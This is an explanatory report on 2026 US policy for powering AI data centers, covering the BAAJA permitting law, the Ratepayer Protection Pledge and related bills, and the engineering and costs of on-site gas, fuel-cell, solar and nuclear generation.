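Congress has just changed rules that a president can't, through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote the first version. On 10 November, Utility Dive's *BAAJA advances to uncertain fate* (2026) reported that the bill had advanced in the Senate, but that the election results cast doubt on its future and Democrats in both chambers wanted more changes. Some of them thought they could write a better bill once they controlled Congress in the new year.

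The Senate passed the bill anyway on 19 November, by 62 votes to 33. The House passed it on 1 December, by 249 to 176, according to *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026), a statement from a conservation group that opposed the bill. Trump signed it two days later, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026).

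The law limits the length and scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. It also makes issued permits harder to revoke, which renewable energy companies wanted as protection against this administration, and extends federal authority over some interstate transmission lines. Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) describes these provisions. The law also cuts the time allowed for suing over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

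The 500 MW gas plant would benefit mainly indirectly. A new interstate pipeline or a wetlands permit could be approved faster, and opponents would have less time to challenge the approval. None of those provisions takes authority over zoning or power plant siting away from state and local governments, and shorter federal reviews do little for a plant that doesn't need one. The law would probably do more for a project on federal land or a data center waiting on a transmission line, though getting the line sooner would weaken the reason to build a private plant.

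Both sides overstated their case about data centers. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", while some supporters insisted it wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap News rejected the supporters' claim, but also denied that the bill only benefits the industry. The bill includes provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Lavelle (2026), in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, reported that opponents also feared the law would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. This follows from the bill's protection for permits, which also covers those this administration grants.

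### Two weeks for gas, three for nuclear

At Davos, Trump promised approvals in two weeks for gas plants and three for nuclear. By March he had loosened that slightly, telling the companies, "You'll have your approvals within two, three or four weeks." He said approvals used to take 20 years, and that applicants could still be rejected after the wait.

The law rules out the shortest of these times for the most important permits. A large gas plant's air permit requires a public comment period of at least 30 days, so it can't be issued in two weeks even if the agency has no questions. When Trump spoke, the Atomic Energy Act required a hearing, with 30 days' notice, on every reactor construction permit. The notice period alone is longer than the three weeks he promised for the whole approval.

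Actual cases took months or years:

| Project | Approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid gas plant for a data center, Tucker County, West Virginia | State air permit | About 5 months (March to August 2025) |
| xAI turbines, Memphis | County air permit | About 6 months (January to July 2025) |
| TerraPower reactor, Wyoming | NRC construction permit | About 2 years (March 2024 to March 2026) |
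| Four test reactors | Energy Department program | Just over 13 months from Trump's order to the deadline they met |

Both gas projects got their air permits in five or six months. That is well under the year that the Clean Air Act allows for large sources, but still 10 to 13 times the two weeks Trump promised. Even the NRC's new 18-month limit, which Trump ordered, is about 26 times as long as three weeks.

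Trump's "two, three or four weeks" may have come from the Interior Department's emergency procedures, which limit environmental reviews to 14 or 28 days. The department has shown that it can meet those limits. In May 2025 it reviewed the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. But that mine was on federal land, on a site with old workings, and it needed other approvals besides the review. If someone told Trump about the limits, he may have assumed that they applied to any power plant.

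Trump's broader complaint is fair, because years of review have delayed useful projects. Companies choosing between a private plant and a ten-year wait for the grid would readily accept a six-month review. A county board's refusal is a bigger concern for them than a missed two-week target, since neither Trump nor the new law can force the board to approve a plant.

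## Is any company bound to supply its own power?

No federal law, order or regulation requires a technology company to make its own electricity. Trump's language grew stronger during 2026, from "letting" companies build power plants in February to "mandated by me" in October, but the law did not change between those statements. In December Congress passed a law that makes new data centers pay the grid costs they cause, but they can still buy all their power from the grid.

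### A permission becomes an obligation

In the Kudlow interview, Trump offered a permission that was mostly for states and counties to give. Two weeks later, in his State of the Union address on 24 February, he told Congress that he had "negotiated the new ratepayer protection pledge" and that the major technology companies had an obligation to provide for their own power needs. In his next sentence he returned to permission, saying they "can build their own power plants as part of their factory". He said nobody's prices would go up as a result, and that in many communities they would fall.

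A president can't create a legal duty by announcing it in a speech. In WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source* (2026), Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, called the announcement "an unenforceable corporate commitment that has no details". Peskoe said data centers get their electricity mainly through contracts with utilities, which state and federal regulators oversee. Any change in how data centers pay has to go through those regulators. Peskoe thought the utilities "hold all the cards here", because they can propose new terms whatever the companies or the president say.

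The details came eight days later, when the companies signed a text.

### The five commitments

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Pledge on 4 March, according to the fact sheet White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The text itself, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, opens with a sweeping demand. Trump calls on the companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need and to pay its full cost, "no matter what". The commitments that follow are narrower:

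1. **New supply.** The companies will build, bring or buy the new generation needed for their new demand, and pay for all of it. The plants have to be "new or otherwise additive", so that they increase the total supply. Where possible, the companies will also add capacity for the public.
2. **Power lines.** They will pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their data centers require, including upgrades to the wider network.
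3. **Payment regardless of use.** They will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it.
4. **Local jobs.** They will hire from the surrounding community and set up training programs.
5. **Backup.** They will coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

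The third commitment covers data centers that never open or that leave early. A utility may need decades to pay off a new power plant. If the customer leaves after five years, other ratepayers can end up with the rest of the cost, unless the customer has agreed to keep paying. But a company can only promise to negotiate a rate that requires this, because the utility and usually a state regulator must also agree to it.

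The first commitment covers "new energy demands", so it excludes the electricity that data centers already use. It also has no deadline. A company could open a data center, run it for years on power from existing plants while its new ones were under construction, and still say it was keeping the commitment.

Nobody has the job of checking, and the text names no penalty. The law firm McDermott, in McDermott's *White House’s “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*, described the Pledge as nonbinding and noted that it leaves open how long the commitment lasts and where the companies' obligations end. (BYOG stands for "bring your own generation".)

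Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* points out that the Pledge doesn't define what counts as new generation. A company could arguably count a restarted nuclear reactor, or an existing contract with a power plant already under construction. If the plant would have been finished anyway, that contract adds nothing to the country's supply. But developers often need a committed buyer before they can borrow money to build, so an early contract may be the reason a plant exists. Amazon's original arrangement at Susquehanna, which relied on existing reactors, would be harder to defend under this wording.

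### Buying power through the grid

Trump's claim in August that data centers were not taking power from the grid doesn't match what the companies had promised. The word "buy" in their promise allows a company to get all its electricity through the grid, as long as it pays for enough new supply.

The usual way to do this is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant. The plant may be a hundred miles from the data center. It feeds electricity into the grid, and the data center draws electricity out. Other plants have to serve the data center at night if the contracted plant is a solar farm, or during repairs if it's a gas plant that breaks down.

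A "virtual" power purchase agreement is looser still, since the company doesn't receive electricity from the plant. Suppose the company guarantees a developer $50 per megawatt-hour. When the market price is $40, the company pays the developer $10, and when it is $65, the developer pays the company $15. The developer gets a steady income, which makes the plant easier to finance, while the data center buys its electricity locally like any other customer. The plant could be in another region, where it would do nothing to relieve a shortage near the data center. McDermott noted that the Pledge does not specify whether companies must use on-site plants, ordinary purchase agreements or virtual ones.

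Three of the other commitments make little sense for a company that has left the grid. An off-grid data center doesn't need upgrades to the public network or a special utility rate, and it has no line through which its backup generators could send power to its neighbors. McDermott raised a version of this problem, asking how companies that generate most of their power behind the meter would also offer generation to the grid, and how much, if anything, they would pay for grid power.

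A White House statement from July supports the looser reading. *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* lists seven successes of the Pledge. Six concern utilities and their customers, such as DTE Energy's agreements with Google and Oracle in Michigan. Only one, a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, is a data center that makes all its own electricity. Its developer, Crusoe, is powering it with on-site gas generators and batteries.

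A company can honor the Pledge in full and still take all its electricity from the grid. The Pledge can have value even then, because a new plant on the grid can help ratepayers as much as one on a data center's site, and possibly more, since its output can go wherever people need it.

### What Proclamation 11014 does

Trump issued a proclamation on the day of the signing, which made the Pledge look more official. The Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists it as Proclamation 11014, published on 9 March.

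A proclamation can have the force of law when a statute gives the president the power to act, as when presidents have changed tariffs under trade laws. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, Trump invoked only the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and cited no particular statute. In the proclamation's two operative sentences, he declared that the Pledge and its commitments put national policy into effect and recorded that seven leading technology companies had accepted the terms that day.

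Neither sentence requires a company to do anything or directs an agency to write a rule. Federal officials can cite the proclamation as stated policy when they make decisions under other laws, but a household whose bill went up could hardly sue based on it.

The proclamation's introduction uses stronger language than the Pledge. In the introduction, the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs won't increase household electricity costs, whereas in the Pledge they "agree to protect" consumers from price hikes. By July the EPA (2026) was calling the five commitments "obligations", although they were still voluntary.

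### The expansion in July

On 23 July Trump added new signers to the Pledge at EPA headquarters, including 23 governors, more than 150 companies and cooperatives that sell electricity, and 29 data center developers. Merino (2026), in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*, put the total at nearly 200, while the White House counted more than 200. By mid-September the Pledge had over 300 signers, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

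The EPA said the Pledge would now cover 80% of all power delivered to American homes and businesses. The White House said the Pledge protected 263 million Americans when a data center is built near them. These figures seem to count all the power and customers of the utilities that signed. They don't measure how much electricity technology companies make or pay for. Data centers used only about 5% of the country's electricity in 2025, so even if every one had its own plant, those plants would supply far less than 80%.

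All 23 governors were Republicans. States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) reported that only three Republican governors had declined: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont. Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026) reported that Democratic governors said the White House had not tried to contact them.

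Some of those Democrats might have been willing to sign. In February Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had said he wanted data centers to generate their own power, and promised faster permits to developers who met his standards for openness and environmental protection. The governor of Virginia, where data centers use a larger share of the electricity than in any other state, was also left out. Utilities in states with Democratic governors could still sign for themselves.

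A governor's signature doesn't necessarily decide what a utility charges. Some governors have a good deal of influence over their state's utility commission, usually because they appoint its members. But voters elect the commissioners in Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors, Brian Kemp and Jeff Landry, joined Trump at the event. Kemp and Landry can support the Pledge, but they can't order the commissions to write it into rates.

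### Can a promise change a contract?

The best argument for the Pledge is that a voluntary promise made at the White House can become binding later, when a company and a utility write it into a contract. If a company agrees to pay for a new substation whether or not the company uses it, and the regulator approves the agreement, the utility can enforce it like any other contract.

A public signature could also affect the negotiations. If Meta asked a state commission to spread the cost of a new power line across all the utility's customers, a consumer advocate could cite the Pledge and ask why Meta isn't paying, as it said it would. Perkins Coie expects regulators to use the Pledge as a benchmark when they divide up costs, even for companies that didn't sign. McDermott thought the companies might benefit too, because common terms across many states would make deals easier to arrange.

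The July expansion strengthens this argument. Peskoe objected in February that the utilities had control, and many of them have now signed. A utility that has promised to protect its other customers would find it harder to defend giving a data center a cheap deal at their expense.

It is hard to show that the Pledge has changed any particular contract. The White House said it was "already delivering real relief" and cited Entergy's agreement with Meta in Louisiana, under which Meta pays all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data center. But Louisiana's regulators approved Entergy's plan to serve that site in August 2025, more than six months before the Pledge. Michigan's regulators approved DTE's contracts for the Oracle site in December 2025, also before the Pledge. The Pledge can't have produced either deal, though it may have influenced later ones.

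States were also already acting. AEP Ohio's tariff, which includes minimum monthly payments, dates from July 2025, and McDermott noted that Chicago-area data centers must pay premiums of millions of dollars for very large connections. Some of the technology companies had already announced similar commitments. OpenAI published its Stargate Community plan on 20 January 2026, six weeks before the signing. The companies quite possibly signed because regulators were about to demand most of what was in the Pledge anyway.

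Guillén reported that energy experts doubted the Pledge would do much to shield consumers, and that critics saw it as a photo opportunity. That seems too dismissive given how many utilities have signed, but the burden of proof is on those who say it works. The test would be whether signing led a company to accept worse terms than a state required, and none of the White House's examples clearly shows this.

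### "Mandated by me"

Early on 21 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, Trump posted on Truth Social that new and large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity". They were to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid, which he said would help prevent price increases. *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (Quasim, 2026) quotes the post at length.

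This went further than anything in the Pledge, because it described a mandate to "make" power, whereas the Pledge is voluntary and also lets companies "bring" or "buy" it. Journalists disagreed about how literally to take the claim. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026), wrote that Trump had "called for" companies to make their own electricity. In the headline *Trump announces mandate forcing AI data centers to pay energy dividends*, Tom's Hardware treated the post as an order, including a part that was only advice.

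That part was about the "dividend". Trump suggested that companies wanting to make their data centers popular should pay the community, or individuals in it. He said he had seen unpopular data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". He named no amount and didn't say who would qualify. Amazon and Meta had recently pledged at least $1 billion each to communities that host their data centers, amid widespread public opposition. A company could pay a dividend while taking all its electricity from the grid.

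No executive order, proclamation or proposed regulation to carry out the mandate seems to have followed by early December. It's hard to see what legal basis a general order could have, given the states' authority over power plants and retail sales. A rule like Florida's could even hinder what Trump asked for, if a company sold its surplus power directly to its neighbors.

*Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that the federal government issued an emergency order the previous week, on 13 October, authorizing a power distributor to direct large-load customers to their backup power if needed. The order gave one company a specific permission for an emergency, but it didn't require anyone to build a power plant.

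Trump could impose a narrower mandate. When the government leases federal land for a data center, it could make on-site generation a condition of the lease. It could also prefer self-powered data centers when it buys computing services. Either would affect only companies that wanted the land or the contract.

### What the House passed

Trump would need an act of Congress to bind every company. The House passed a bill in September that its supporters presented as writing the Pledge into law, but it wouldn't require any data center to generate electricity.

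The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, came from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 on 21 July, two days before Trump expanded the Pledge. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, described Congress and the White House as working in parallel that week. The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on 16 September.

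The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, the 1978 law that helped factories sell their surplus power. The law lists federal standards that state regulators have to consider. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), a version of the bill drafted for the committee, would add a 22nd standard. Under it, data centers with demand of at least 100 MW would pay the full cost of any new generation, transmission or local distribution upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*.

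To "consider" the standard, each state commission would have to start reviewing it within a year of the bill becoming law and finish within two. It could then adopt the standard, change it or reject it. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld this approach in 1982 in Mississippi's challenge to the original law, partly because states remained free to reject the standards.

Evans told the committee that the bill "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge" and "does not impose a federal mandate". Both can be true because the Pledge isn't a mandate either.

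The industry's main complaint was that other large power users should pay too. An earlier draft covered any very large customer, but the committee narrowed it to data centers. The Data Center Coalition, which represents Amazon, Google and Microsoft among others, had supported the earlier draft and argued that the change left the public exposed to the costs of serving other growing industries. That is a reasonable point, since a power line costs the same whether it serves a data center or a steelworks.

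*House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026, Utility Dive) reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the existing trend of states adopting special tariffs for large loads. The analysts also correctly predicted that it would not become law before the midterms.

### Blocked in the Senate

On 17 September, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican with his own companion bill, asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. Heinrich wanted the Senate to pass a different bill that would force large power users to finance the grid infrastructure they need in return for reliable transmission service. Bernie Moreno, the other Ohio Republican, objected to passing Heinrich's preferred bill.

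A formal vote on 30 September also failed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported that the vote to take up the bill was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs. The Republican leader, John Thune, replied that Democrats were denying Republicans a win in an election year.

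Schumer was right that the bill would require little of anyone. A state that wants to protect its ratepayers can already adopt such a rule, and a reluctant state could hold its hearing and then refuse. The bill would matter most in states where regulators haven't addressed the question, because it would set a deadline and make them decide in public. That benefit is modest, but it's hard to see what ratepayers would lose. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

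### A bill that would require private power

The GRID Act, the proposal closest to Trump's October claim, came eight months before it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in the same week as the Kudlow interview. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, from Senator Hawley's office, cited Trump's wish that Americans never pay higher bills because of data centers.

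The U.S. Senate bill *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would apply to private data centers with a power demand of 20 MW or more. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, a company could not build or run a new one unless all the center's energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

Existing data centers would have ten years to leave the grid. In the meantime, each would need an annual certificate from the Energy Department showing that it wasn't raising other people's rates. A data center that was raising them could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.

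The bill counts any data center that isn't yet operating as new. An almost finished campus with a signed utility contract but no generators would therefore have six months to find another source of power or stay closed. Many would stay closed because of how long it takes to get turbines and permits.

It would also rule out much of what Trump has asked for. Companies couldn't sell surplus electricity to the grid or offer it their backup generators in a shortage. They also couldn't meet the requirement by paying for a new plant elsewhere and taking its power through public lines. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported arguments for and against the bill from both the AI and energy industries within days of its introduction.

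Such a strict rule would be easy to check, because regulators wouldn't have to work out which customer caused which upgrade if data centers had no grid connection. But the public would lose any new supply the companies might have shared, and their contribution to the cost of the existing grid.

| Measure | What it asks of data centers | Can they use grid power? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
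| The Pledge | Pay for new supply and grid upgrades | Yes | Voluntary |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Pay for upgrades, in states that adopt the standard | Yes | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| Heinrich's alternative | Finance the grid infrastructure they need | Yes | Blocked in the Senate |
| GRID Act | Supply all their own power, including backup | No, after ten years for existing sites | Introduced, not passed |
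| BAAJA | Pay the grid costs assigned to them | Yes | Law |

### The duty that became law

BAAJA, the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December, went further than the House bill on costs. It requires new AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). This requirement is legally binding, unlike anything in the Pledge, but it obliges companies to pay those costs, not to supply their own power.

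Regulators still have to work out the amounts. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to begin writing the rules, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* (2026). Until FERC finishes, companies won't know exactly how it will calculate the share they have to pay.

The law also gives some companies a reason to install generators. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026) reported that eligible sites can pay less for transmission if they choose "non-firm" service, which lets the grid operator cut their supply when the system is short of power. A data center with its own plant could keep its computers running during these cuts, so the discount is worth more to it than to one that would have to shut down.

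## How does a data center make its own electricity?

Most private plants run on natural gas, and many consist of dozens or hundreds of small machines. Large turbines make cheaper electricity, but a company that orders one now may not get it until 2031. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, which relies more on equipment deals and permits than on press releases, found that about 75% of the generating equipment it identified, or 23 GW, was gas-fired. Almost none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term.

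### The machines

The figures below for small gas machines and fuel cells come mostly from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Those for large turbines, solar and nuclear power come mostly from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual comparison by the investment bank Lazard. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. It is only roughly comparable between machines, because some makers don't count the heat that escapes in water vapor as part of the fuel's energy.

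| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Capital cost per kilowatt | Wait | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine with steam turbine | About 400 MW | 52–60% | $1,450–2,100 | About 5 years, then 2 to install | Google, Wyoming |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months in late 2025, now often longer | Google, Armstrong County, Texas |
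| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 40–45% | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | As little as 3 months | Nebius, New Jersey |
| Solar with batteries | Any | – | $8,500–15,000 per kilowatt of steady load | 1–2 years | Crusoe, Sparks, Nevada |
| Nuclear reactor | About 1,100 MW | 33% | $12,300–17,570 | 7 years or more | Amazon, Berwick, Pennsylvania (existing reactors) |

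**Large gas turbines.** A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. Google is pairing more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines with fuel cells at its Wyoming campus, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

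S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reported in July that delivery times for gas turbines have reached five years. In one quarter, GE Vernova, the largest maker, shipped 3 GW of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW, according to EUCI. Prices are rising too. Lazard has seen quotes of $2,400–2,600 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants due after 2028.

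Turbine blades are the main bottleneck. They are grown as single crystals of nickel alloy to survive extreme heat and speed, and only four Western firms make most of them. These firms also supply parts for jet engines. Both they and the turbine makers have been slow to build new factories because they remember how orders collapsed after 2001. The shortage is attracting competitors, though. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reported an Italian maker's return in September.

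A data center can generate electricity with **aeroderivative turbines**, which are adapted from jet engines. Some models fit on a pair of trucks, and a crew can install one in two to four weeks. They reach full power within ten minutes but burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. Google is installing 930 MW of them at an off-grid campus in Texas. Similar small industrial turbines cost slightly less but start more slowly. xAI rented these for its first Memphis data center.

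Even small turbines are now hard to get. Holbrook and colleagues found that turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030, and that buyers had begun paying for other companies' places in the queue. One slot sold for 16% more than its original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

**Piston engines** work like car engines but can be more than 45 feet long. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County uses over five hundred, each producing 4.25 MW. They burn less fuel than turbines at partial load, and factories can expand production more easily because the engines are mostly ordinary iron and steel. INNIO, which makes the OpenAI engines, plans to increase production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The drawback is maintenance, since a fleet of 500 engines that each need minor servicing every 2,000 hours requires about 40 services a week.

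A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It still emits carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that causes smog, so the air permit is easier to get. Nebius, a cloud company, replaced its planned combustion generators with 328 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Bloom said in 2025 that it would deliver power to Oracle's data centers within 90 days, according to TechTarget. Fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt as engines and need replacing every five or six years.

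**Solar with batteries.** Solar panels cost only $1,250–1,850 per kilowatt, but they average 20–30% of their maximum output, so a steady load of 1 kilowatt needs at least 3.3 to 5 kilowatts of panels. Sixteen hours of batteries add about $4,300–5,800 at Lazard's prices. The total is the $8,500–15,000 in the table, which doesn't allow for losses or a cloudy week.

A cloudy week can greatly raise the cost of off-grid power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) modeled off-grid plants across the continental United States. Power cost $210 per megawatt-hour at a site in Colorado and $610 at a foggy site in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year, because the worst five days in California were much darker.

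The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, but it has the grid as backup.

**Nuclear reactors.** Lazard bases its cost range on the two newest large US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. Small modular reactors may be quicker to build, but Lazard's illustrative cost for them is $214 per megawatt-hour, about the same as for Vogtle. Pandey and colleagues don't expect new reactors to supply much power to data centers before about 2029.

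Gas dominates the orders among the fuels Trump listed to Kudlow. Oil is mostly used as diesel for emergencies. For example, one developer, Nexus, has applied to install 152 MW of diesel generators beside 613 MW of gas engines. New nuclear plants for data centers are still being planned.

None of the orders described in the two SemiAnalysis articles involve coal, and it would make a poor backup. Lazard estimates that a coal plant takes at least five years to build and costs $3,495–7,405 per kilowatt, and a cold boiler needs hours to heat up. Trump's underlying worry, that someone could cut off the gas, is reasonable. Developers can guard against this with a second pipeline, a tank of liquefied gas or machines that also burn another fuel.

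### Why the plant has to be larger than its load

Suppose a data center needs a steady 100 MW and buys engines of 10 MW each. Every engine is available 95% of the time, and they fail independently of each other. With ten engines, the chance that all of them are available at once is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The data center would be short of power 40% of the time, though usually by only one engine.

With 13 engines, it has enough power as long as no more than three are out. The chances of zero, one, two or three engines being out are 51.3%, 35.1%, 11.1% and 2.1%, which add up to about 99.7%. The same calculation for other numbers of engines, at $1,850 per kilowatt, gives:

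| Engines | Chance that at least ten are available | Hours short per year | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 3,515 | $185 million |
| 11 | 89.8% | 893 | $204 million |
| 12 | 98.0% | 171 | $222 million |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 | $241 million |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 | $259 million |
| 15 | 99.995% | Less than 1 | $278 million |

The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time on average, which means about six hours of outages a year. Data centers have usually required 99.99% or better, which they get by adding batteries and diesel generators to a grid connection. Thirteen engines fall well short of 99.99%, and reaching it would take 15.

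The three spare engines in the 13-engine plant add $56 million, or 30%, to its capital cost. That comes to about $6 for every megawatt-hour the data center uses, if the amount is spread over 20 years at 7.7% interest, the average cost of capital in Lazard's analysis.

Generators on the same site can fail together. A heat wave weakens every turbine, and a broken pipeline can stop them all, however many spares there are. A single large plant is also riskier than a group of small ones. S&P Global (2026) estimated that a combined-cycle plant is out of service 2% of the time for breakdowns and 7% for planned maintenance, or about 33 days a year. A data center that relied on one would need backup with nearly the capacity of a second plant.

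A data center can reduce its risk of running short by using less power in an emergency. If it can switch off a tenth of its load, 13 engines leave it short for only about two and a half hours a year. AI training can tolerate interruptions better than a bank's computers. In their solar model, Newkirk and colleagues found that 99% availability was usually worth paying for, but the extra computing from 99.9% availability wasn't worth the cost anywhere.

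Companies are nevertheless building in large margins of generating capacity. Meta's plant in New Albany, Ohio, has 306 MW of turbines and engines to deliver 200 MW. OpenAI's Shackelford County site has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing, although most of the difference is for cooling and only 10–17% is for spares.

These spares are one source of the surplus that Trump said companies would sell. On average, 12.35 of the 13 engines are available, which leaves more than 23 MW beyond what the data center needs. A half-empty data center with a finished power plant would have even more to sell. But the owner needs the spare engines whenever others break down, so the neighbors can't rely on them. Running them also takes fuel and maintenance.

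### Demand that swings within seconds

Training an AI model requires thousands of chips, which calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. At xAI's first Memphis data center, these swings reached 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

A power system has to match supply to demand at every moment. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' heavy spinning parts, which slow down. The frequency of the electricity, normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), drops with them. The initial rate of the drop is approximately:

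60 × jump in demand ÷ (2 × inertia × generating capacity)

Inertia is measured here as the number of seconds the energy in the spinning parts could supply the generators' full output. With three seconds of inertia and 100 MW of generators, a 20 MW jump in demand lowers the frequency by 2 hertz per second. After half a second, the frequency would have fallen from 60 to 59 hertz, which can trip protective equipment. On a grid with 400 GW of generators running, the same jump would lower the frequency by only 0.0005 hertz per second.

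An engine's fuel controls can correct for a single jump in demand, but they are too slow for swings that repeat several times a second. These swings also constantly twist the shafts, which wears them out. Deep dips in demand can increase pollution too, because the burners in modern turbines keep emissions low only above about half of full power.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a simulation of a site powered only by gas turbines. The turbines' output followed the swings in power demand from AI training, and they kept running through sudden voltage spikes. The simulation suggests that such a site can work without batteries, but it provides less evidence about how long the turbines would last.

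Batteries handle rapid changes in demand. They charge when demand dips and discharge when it jumps, so the generators supply close to the average. This takes very little stored energy. Supplying 20 MW for one second uses 5.6 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what a typical electric car holds, but the battery has to deliver all 20 MW immediately. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in Memphis. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds private plants, said in July that battery power averaged half of gas capacity across the company's data center clients.

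Some developers add flywheels, heavy spinning wheels that store energy. Operators can also limit how fast the chips increase their power use. Or they can have the chips do dummy calculations during pauses, which wastes electricity but keeps demand steady.

Fuel cells respond slowly and have no spinning parts. Bloom has said its cells need no extra equipment to handle swings in power demand, but Holbrook and colleagues describe systems that depend on supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very fast. They estimate that the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW.

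At an off-grid site that uses only solar panels and batteries, ordinary circuit breakers may not trip during a short circuit. Breakers recognize a short circuit by its surge of current. Engines and turbines can produce five to ten times their normal current, but batteries and solar equipment produce only up to about twice theirs. Developers can fix this by adding rotating machines, which increases the cost.

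### Why companies pay more to start sooner

Power from the grid is usually cheaper than power generated on site. Newkirk and colleagues assumed a grid price of $55 per megawatt-hour in Houston and $185 in southeastern California. In their model, small gas plants of 10–20 MW in eastern Colorado produced power for $250–300. Off-grid solar power in West Texas cost $270, even with a cost-saving design that keeps the whole site on direct current. The grid prices leave out new power lines and substations for the grid connection, so they probably understate the cost of grid power somewhat.

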